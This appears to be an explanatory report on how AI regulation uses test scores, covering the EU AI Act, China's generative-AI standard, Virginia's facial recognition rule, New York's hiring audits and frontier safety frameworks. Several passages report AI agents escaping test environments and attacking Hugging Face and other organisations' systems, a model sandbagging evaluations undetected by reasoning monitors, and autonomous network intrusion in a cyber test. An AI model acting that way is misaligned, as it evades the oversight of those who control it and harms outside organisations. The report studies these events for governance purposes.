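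Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how removing a benchmark changes the ranking of models, and concluded that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order. Removing HumanEval gave a tau of 0.932, which means that 18 of the 528 pairs among the 33 models changed order. That is a very small change for a general ranking, but a legal threshold depends on the few pairs that include the reference model, and those can be among the 18.

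Test conditions can distort results more than the choice of benchmark does. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, came 31st of 33 because it repeatedly reached its token limit before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues point this out and describe their run as a proof of concept. A regulator that applied the formula mechanically would have classified a strong model as one of the weakest.

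Principal component analysis gives the most weight to benchmarks whose scores correlate most with the others. If the basket included a test of an unusual skill, such as troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, and only a few otherwise ordinary models did well on it, that test would get little weight, even though it might be the one most relevant to catastrophic risk. The index measures general ability, as its designers intended, but under Recital 111 it should also be a strong predictor of risk. Hobbhahn and colleagues compare benchmarks with one another without checking them against any record of harm, and they leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under the Act.

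### Do these benchmarks still separate the best models?

Under the proposal's rule, a benchmark is saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. HumanEval would not have counted as saturated in the example, since the top three scores were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, although Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that it no longer distinguished the leading models. Some test items have wrong answers in the key, which puts the real maximum below 100%, so under the proposal the regulator could lower the ceiling.

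Models have improved a lot since then. GPQA-diamond had the most room for higher scores in early 2025, but Google reported 91.9% for its Gemini 3 Pro that November. The four question-and-answer benchmarks can probably still distinguish weak models from strong ones, but they are now poor tools for distinguishing the strongest models from those just behind them, which is the distinction the Act depends on.

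The Commission has not written the index into the law. As of 27 July 2026, Article 51 still mentioned "indicators and benchmarks" without naming any, and the only number it gave was the computing threshold of 10²⁵. The proposal carries a notice that it does not represent the Commission's position. For now, then, the computing threshold decides most cases.

### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluations

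Once a model is classified as carrying systemic risk, its developer uses test results to help show that it is managing that risk. The main guidance is a voluntary code that independent experts drafted, and its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Commission's list of dangers includes chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Public benchmarks cover these dangers unevenly.

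Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), evaluations are one of five parts of the analysis of each risk. The developer also gathers information from sources other than the model, works out how the harm could occur, estimates its probability and severity, and monitors the model after release. The evaluations must usually be at least state of the art, though a less advanced method is allowed if it can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code accepts many methods, including benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies, and it asks for some open-ended testing to find behaviour that prepared tests would miss. Testers must also bring out the model's abilities about as well as a realistic misuser could, so that a developer cannot get a reassuring score simply by making little effort.

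When a developer releases a model, it sends the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report has a wider purpose than the model cards of 2018, because it must explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. It includes evaluation results with samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so the AI Office can see some of the material a score is based on. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators. The developer must update the report when it has reason to think the argument for accepting the risk has weakened, and regularly for its most capable models.

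On paper, benchmark results are used as evidence. A good result does not satisfy the duty by itself, because the developer has to connect it to an argument about risk and keep checking that argument after release. But the developer also defines the risk levels used to judge the result, and a weak argument can still look thorough.

Under the Act, developers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate that they meet their duties until official European standards exist. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the Commission has confirmed the Code as adequate for this purpose. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties.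 Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed by July 2026. Meta had not, and X had signed only the safety chapter.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

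The Commission first used these powers within weeks. In July, agents running on OpenAI models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission then sent requests for information to more than 30 companies. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

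Many of the questions were about copyright and training data. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission therefore asked how companies act on test results, as well as what the results were. As of 11 October, it was still reviewing the replies and had not announced any breach, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

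In November the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a press report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The incidents led the Commission to reopen a question that the companies' own evaluations might otherwise have closed.

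The AI Office is trying to rely less on what companies tell it. In September it was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and since 10 August a separate regulation has set out how developers must give it access to a model and how it appoints independent experts. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers took effect. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and a number of researchers and politicians complained that the most demanding duties still rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify both evaluation results and computing totals, which also come from developers.

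The AI Office has also taken a position on two parts of the Code that affect how much one can conclude from a test result. On 17 July 2026 it discussed both with companies that have signed the Code, and it published a report of the meeting on 3 August.

Some developers' safety frameworks include a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer go ahead with a model that would otherwise need stronger safeguards, on the grounds that a competitor has already released a comparably dangerous one and another adds little risk. The reasoning is sound if attackers can switch to the competitor's model. But each developer can then point to another, and the acceptable level of risk rises with the least careful company. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office said developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances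 and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin reports that the Office will also demand strict evidence, but has not yet settled on a method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe.

The AI Office told the companies that analysing how people use a model after release can also feed into the assessment of systemic risk, adding to the evaluations done before release. But companies hold nearly all of this information, so its value will depend on how much they are required to share.

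### Accuracy scores for high-risk systems

By contrast, the Act classifies most other risky systems as high-risk based on uses such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control, whatever their capabilities. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while a very capable general-purpose model may not be until someone builds it into such a program.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The developer must state the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions that come with the system. The article also requires the Commission to work with specialist bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and other measurement methods. It sets no minimum score, so whether a recruitment tool that is right 90% of the time is accurate enough depends on how much harm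 its mistakes cause, who suffers them and whether a person checks the result.

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are still missing, and developers would then have to decide for themselves what counts as appropriate. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Commission can limit Article 15 for products where other EU law protects people at least as well, and has until August 2027 to identify those cases.

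## Which laws turn a test result directly into a pass or a fail?

The EU AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems without naming a figure. China's standard for generative AI services does set percentages that a model's answers have to reach. Virginia allowed its police to use facial recognition software only if the software scored at least 98% in a federal test, but that law expired on 1 July 2026. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate a ratio that compares how often the tools select people from different groups, and to publish the result. The city sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer with a bad result can still comply.

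### China's 90% pass rate

In China, a company must file a generative AI service with the authorities before launch if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The filing includes a report on a safety assessment. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, set out how to carry out that assessment. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The T marks a recommended standard, which does not bind companies by itself. But the committee wrote it partly to support filing, and a company that ignored it would have to persuade officials in some other way that its service was safe. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, and their own models have to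 undergo the assessment.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and the provider has to write a bank of test questions that covers all of them.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Incitement to subvert state power, separatism, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
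| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering physical or mental health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, content that cannot help the user | 20 |

The question bank needs at least 2,000 questions, and the provider should update it every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, put them to the model and check the answers by hand. They also use keyword lists or classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, to check the answers to a draw of at least 1,000 questions. An answer qualifies if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers have to qualify in each check.

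Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The first contains questions the model should refuse, such as requests for help with inciting ethnic hatred, and the model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, and it should refuse no more than 5% of 300. Without the second test, a developer could pass the first by making the model refuse everything.

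The provider may run all these tests itself or hire an outside firm. Under the 2024 document, at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign an in-house report. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) points out that GB/T 45654 does not mandate any particular academic benchmark. The 90% threshold applies to everyone, but the questions vary in difficulty, so two services with equal scores may have faced very different tests.

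Scoring can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues report that their own program could read only 44% of one model's answers to a truthfulness test and counted the rest as wrong. A keyword filter can make the opposite mistake, letting an abusive answer qualify because it fails to recognise the abuse.

A single percentage for all 31 risks allows a model to fail badly on some of them. Suppose a provider's bank has exactly 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 20 on each of the 14 risks in the last three groups. Each of these risks accounts for 1% of the bank, so a model that gave a bad answer to every question about endangering people's health would lose about one percentage point. A model could fail completely on nine of the 14 risks and still have an expected score of 91%. The eight political and social risks in the first group have at least 400 questions in total, so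 a model that failed all of those could score no more than about 80%. The calculation also gives the same weight to an answer that encourages self-harm as to one that is merely useless.

The 90% pass mark applies to what the model produces before any filtering. The standard also requires providers to screen what users type, to employ people who monitor the service and to handle complaints. Users should therefore see fewer bad answers than the pass mark suggests, especially as most never ask the sort of question in the test bank.

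The 31 risks concern the content of a model's answers. The 2024 document also had a clause instructing providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. Because the clause was outside the list of 31, it required no test questions, and the requirements chapters of the 2025 standard omit it. A provider could still include questions about weapons under national security, but a model can pass without them. China's test therefore largely leaves out the dangers that the EU's Code of Practice concentrates on.

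The two documents also treat failure differently. Under the 2024 rules, a provider that missed a requirement could explain why and offer proof that another measure achieved the same effect. The report would then conclude that the service partly met the requirements, which left officials room for judgment. The test methods in the 2025 standard allow only "compliant" or "non-compliant" for each item, and an item is normally compliant only if the test produces every expected result. But these methods are in an appendix for reference, and so are the refusal rates of 95% and 5%, while the 90% rate is a requirement in the main text. The 90% rate is therefore closer to a definition of acceptable risk, and officials have more room to treat the refusal rates as evidence.

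Little is known about the test results, because companies send their reports to the authorities and the 2024 document did not require them to publish their scores. The standard's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, say it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

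### Virginia's 98% match rate

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. A 2022 act then allowed 14 uses, such as identifying a suspect, a missing person or a trafficking victim. The state's purchasing office could approve only software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had tested. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* required the software to achieve at least 98% true positives on "one or more datasets relevant to the application". It also required "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender, but gave no number for "minimal".

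The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update*, a training document for prosecutors and police, describes the rule as stronger than it was, summarising it as 98% across all demographic groups. Under the statute, a program could have reached 98% overall on one dataset while doing worse for some groups, provided that someone judged the difference minimal. *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, an article in the Georgetown law school's technology review, warned that the bill's weaknesses might especially affect people of colour.

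The purchasing office required more than the statute did. According to the Virginia Department of General Services' *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025), every approved program had reached 98% on at least five datasets in NIST's verification test or on three in its identification test. Verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. Identification means searching a large collection for one face, as police do with a picture of a suspect. A program could therefore qualify for police searches based on its verification results alone.

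### What 98% means in a police search

A true positive rate of 98% means the program finds the right person in 98 of every 100 searches where that person's photograph is in the database. Police often search for somebody whose photograph is not in the database, and the 98% does not cover those searches.

The heading of Virginia's approved list refers to identification results at "R=1, T=0". In NIST's notation, R=1 means the right person has to come first in the list of candidates. T=0 means there is no minimum similarity score, so the program always puts somebody first, however poor the resemblance.

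Suppose, as an invented example, that a police force runs 1,000 searches this way with a program that performs as well as Virginia required. The person in the picture is in the database in 400 of those searches.

| | Person is in the database | Person is not in the database | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person comes first | 392 | 0 | 392 |
| Wrong person comes first | 8 | 600 | 608 |
| All searches | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

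If p is the share of searches in which the person is in the database and s is the true positive rate, then

P(first candidate is the right person) = p × s = 0.40 × 0.98 = 0.392

The program passes with 98%, yet its first candidate is the wrong person in about 61% of searches. Most of that error comes from p, which NIST cannot measure because it depends on whose photographs the police hold. The value of s can also fall, because several of NIST's datasets consist of posed photographs, such as mugshots and visa pictures, while police may have only a blurred still from a security camera. If s fell to 70% on such images, the first candidate would be the wrong person in 72% of searches.

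A trained examiner is supposed to catch these errors. If the examiner accepted 95% of the right candidates and rejected 90% of the wrong ones, about 372 right and 61 wrong candidates would remain, and one lead in seven would point to an innocent person. If the examiner rejected only half of the wrong candidates, 304 of them would remain, and 45% of the leads would be wrong. The state's 98% rule was the same in both cases. The Department of General Services acknowledged in its directive to police that fair outcomes also depend on skilled examiners, strict adherence to policy and sound investigation.

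Verification scores leave a different gap, because a low false match rate can still produce errors in a large search. NIST measures how many genuine pairs a program misses while holding false matches to a very low rate, such as one in a million. That rate is reassuring at a passport gate, where the program makes one comparison. A search through 3 million photographs makes 3 million comparisons, so the same rate would produce three false matches on average.

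### Wrongful arrests and Virginia's record

The best-known wrongful arrest is that of Robert Williams, a Michigan man whom police held for 30 hours in January 2020. According to the Royal Examiner's *Facial Recognition in Policing is Getting State-by-State Guardrails*, police had run security footage from a Detroit watch shop through the state's system, which listed his expired driving licence photo as a possible match. A security contractor who had seen only the footage then picked Williams out of a set of photographs, and police made the mistake worse by treating this as confirmation.

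Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 after another false match. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. None of these arrests took place in Virginia. They are only the cases that came to light, so researchers cannot calculate an error rate from them. They would also need to know the number of searches.

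Other provisions of Virginia's 2022 act addressed this danger more directly than the 98% rule did. Police could not cite a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant, and the State Police had to write procedures for a second examiner to confirm any finding. Police also had to publish how many searches they ran, how many led to candidates and closed cases, and the demographic details of the people whose images they searched. With these records, the state could have compared the laboratory score with results in the field.

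There were no results to compare, because the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024. Of the 199 forces the agency surveyed, 154 gave usable answers, and three of those said they had used it. Two of the three had withheld their data because of continuing investigations, and the third did not know it had to report. Lack of money was the most common reason for not considering the technology, and a few forces mentioned the difficulty of meeting the state's policy and reporting requirements. The Virginia State Police had software but reported no use from 2022 to 2024, and its *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) records no searches in 2025.

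The legislature had asked the department for recommendations on accuracy across demographic groups, but the department made none because it lacked data. The act then expired. For campus police, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows that the 2021 bar on use without express permission is back in force, and the parallel rule for local police presumably is too. Virginia's 98% rule thus ended after four years without evidence on whether software that met it led to fewer mistakes.

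### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit and candidates have been notified (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. An independent auditor must do the audit within the year before the tool is used, and the employer must post a summary. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

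The audit's central figure is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, it is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. In the invented example below, 200 people from each of four groups apply for a job.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
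|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.63 |

The tool selects 160 of 400 men (40%) and 130 of 400 women (32.5%), so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.81. The ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants is also 0.81. Both are just above 0.8, the old rule of thumb in American employment law, under which a lower ratio suggests discrimination. In the combined figures, the whole difference comes from the lower selection rate for Black women. A company that made only the two broad comparisons might never have noticed this, so the city's requirement to compare combined groups is an improvement.

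Even so, Local Law 144 would allow an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.63 to publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination law would still apply, and the published figure could help a rejected applicant bring a case.

Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. The auditor then uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss differences among the top scorers. If half the men and half the women scored above the median, both groups would have a ratio of 1.00, even if the employer interviewed only the 20 highest scorers and 18 of them were men.

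The ratio doesn't measure how well the tool chooses workers. A tool that picked people at random would have ratios close to 1.00 in a large sample. The audits cover only race and sex, so a tool that rejected most older or disabled applicants could still do well in them. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Employers decide whether the law covers them. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* describes how the city's rules narrowed this phrase to tools whose output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides conclusions reached by other means, including a person's decision. A firm whose recruiters consider the score alongside other information can conclude that it needs no audit.

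For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the recruitment pages of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (under 5%) and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. An outsider cannot tell these employers apart from those that ignored the law. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but employers with poor ratios also had an obvious reason to decide that the law did not apply.

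In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city's department had found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits, according to the Comptroller's statement (reprinted by the local site 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. These would improve checks on employers that the law covers, but an employer could still argue that its recruiters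 give other factors more weight.

### What each number made visible

Defenders of fixed numbers value certainty and ease of checking, which are considerable advantages. A Chinese start-up can work out before launch how many questions to write and what score it needs. A police chief in Virginia could look up a program on a list. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), from a trade body whose members sell such systems, notes that Virginia was the first state to require NIST testing for police and that many people consider the test essential for getting the best technology. A minimum also keeps out the worst products, since a program that misses one known face in five is a poor basis for an investigation. In New York, the Comptroller's staff could find possible breaches partly because they were looking for a particular document,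 whereas a general duty to hire fairly would have given them much less to look for.

| | Made visible | Removed from view |
|---|---|---|
| China | How often a model's unfiltered answers contain a listed risk, and whether it refuses too much or too little | How serious the bad answers are, how hard the questions were, and most help with weapons or hacking |
| Virginia | How often software finds a face that is there to be found | What it returns when the face is not there, and how well examiners check the result |
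| New York City | Gaps between groups by race and sex, where an employer posts an audit | The tool's usefulness, its effect on older and disabled applicants, and every employer that opts out |

Officials in China and Virginia could require a test score in advance because it measured a product before anyone used it. The impact ratio is usually calculated from a tool's real decisions about applicants, so it is closer to the harm. But New York attached no consequence to the ratio, and an employer can fail only by not having an audit or not publishing it.

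The laws also differed in how easily outsiders could check compliance. Anyone could compare Virginia's approved list with NIST's published results. A job applicant in New York can read an audit if the employer posts one. In China the questions, the answers and the score usually stay with the company and the officials who receive its filing, so the public has to trust that the test was fair and that the model passed.

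## Who sets the thresholds when the law points to the developer's own tests?

SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, but sets no pass mark. The framework is a company's own policy on which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, so the companies had chosen their thresholds before any legislature referred to them.

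### Tiers, tests and safeguards

A framework starts with capability tiers, each describing something a model could do, or help somebody do, that would make severe harm more likely. Tests indicate whether a model has reached a tier, and a model that has reached one needs particular safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model reaches the High tier if it gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical tier could help an expert create a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens, or could make a biological threat from start to finish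 without human help. OpenAI needs safeguards for that model during development, even if it never plans to release it.

Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a tier. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can accept them or ask for slower work, such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

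In this process a score is evidence, and the panel can overrule it. But the availability of tests also affects which risks the framework covers. OpenAI closely tracks only risks that meet five criteria, one of which is that it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. The 2025 version moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. It dropped political persuasion because it did not meet the criteria, which require harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

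Google DeepMind (2025) uses early-warning evaluations to test for tiers it calls Critical Capability Levels. It applies some safeguards before a model reaches a level, and in April 2026 it added another kind of tier, Tracked Capability Levels, in some subjects. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a series of rising safety levels, with a promise to stop training if the safeguards for the next level were not ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that promise, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little while its competitors continued. It now relies more on regular risk reports, in which it argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

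*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, lists features that many of these policies share, including conditions for halting development, attempts to bring out a model's full ability, and a procedure for changing the policy.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Some tests are much better at showing that a danger is absent than at showing that it is present. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about growing viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through the laboratory work, but one that answers them all may still be of little use in a laboratory. OpenAI makes this distinction in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements.

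In an invented example, one model in five is dangerous, and a company can test models with a quiz or with a trial in which novices try laboratory work with a model's help.

| | Quiz | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that succeed | 99% | 50% |
| Harmless models that succeed | 60% | 1% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it succeeds | 29% | 93% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if it fails | 0.6% | 11% |

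A model that fails the quiz is almost certainly harmless, but passing only raises the chance that it is dangerous from 20% to 29%. Success in the trial is strong evidence of danger, while failure still leaves an 11% chance that the company has missed a dangerous model. Quizzes are cheap enough to give to every model, and OpenAI reserves the expensive studies for cases that seem to need them.

Ruling out a danger also depends on the model performing at its full ability. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse on safety grounds, gives them the best tools available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. That bound may still be too low if the model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to do badly in evaluations without getting caught, it could go undetected by the systems that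 read its reasoning. The Preparedness Framework suggests finding a test method that overcomes this problem, or else assuming a cautiously high level of ability.

### When every model solves the test

If harmless models improve until they all pass the quiz, passing no longer changes the 20% chance that a model is dangerous. The test then provides no information about the danger, even though scores have risen.

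This has happened quickly in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long hacking tasks would take a human expert and records the longest ones that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of those tasks was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May that two newer models had outperformed that trend, and that the latest models were beginning to exceed the limits of AISI's tests.

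The usual response is to build a harder test. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model's training data might have included some of the answers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then built an internal version from 20 serious flaws in V8, a program that runs code in web browsers, all disclosed between June and August. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A test like this works only until the next model has trained on those flaws too.

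Companies also rely on human judgement. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability. The company relied partly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. People who use a model every day know things about it that a benchmark cannot capture, but 16 employees are a small sample, and they were judging their own employer's product.

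A more cautious response is to treat an unclear result as a positive one. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. OpenAI has done the same with some models. This puts the burden of proof on those who want fewer safeguards, so a test that is no longer informative leads to a delayed release instead of an approved one.

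### From a simulated network to a "Critical" rating

In December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cybersecurity test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy that had taken five months to build. The models started on a machine with access to the network but no login, and had to obtain a scrambled password that would give them control of the company's research systems. AISI gave them no hints and, unlike in an earlier test, had not planted a route in.

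AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

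Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical tier in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from end to end, given only a high-level goal. AISI's test bears mainly on the second criterion, and the table compares the test results with each part of it.

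| Part of the definition | What happened in the test | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| A high-level goal only | The models received an objective and no hints | The objective was narrow |
| Novel strategies | They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests | Experts have to judge what counts as novel |
| End to end | They went from having no login to controlling the research systems | A setup error let them reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside |
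| Hardened targets | The network had encrypted or signed traffic and automated protection on its computers | It had no human defenders, lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and had one Windows protection switched off |

AISI thinks the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's view that both meet the Critical threshold, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Success in this test is good evidence that the ability exists, and the caveats mostly concern how far it would carry over to a defended network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

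OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating three months before the AISI result, based on its own tests and on experts who had watched the model break through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Another outside evaluator, Irregular, had been less sure. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On that evidence alone, OpenAI could have argued for the lower High rating, which covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The Critical tier drops the word "reasonably", so the rating depends heavily on how someone interprets that word.

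### What the rating required

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework did not include that standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical tier.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical tier for Astra. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was still promising to revise the framework. It had paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and its largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI announced the Critical rating and said in the same post that it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release.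 It released the model two days later.

OpenAI took most of its precautions before the formal rating. They addressed the risks of malicious users and of the model taking harmful action on its own. The company encrypted stored copies of Astra and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. It also monitored every use of the model with tools, through a system that could alert staff to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. For the public release, the company initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

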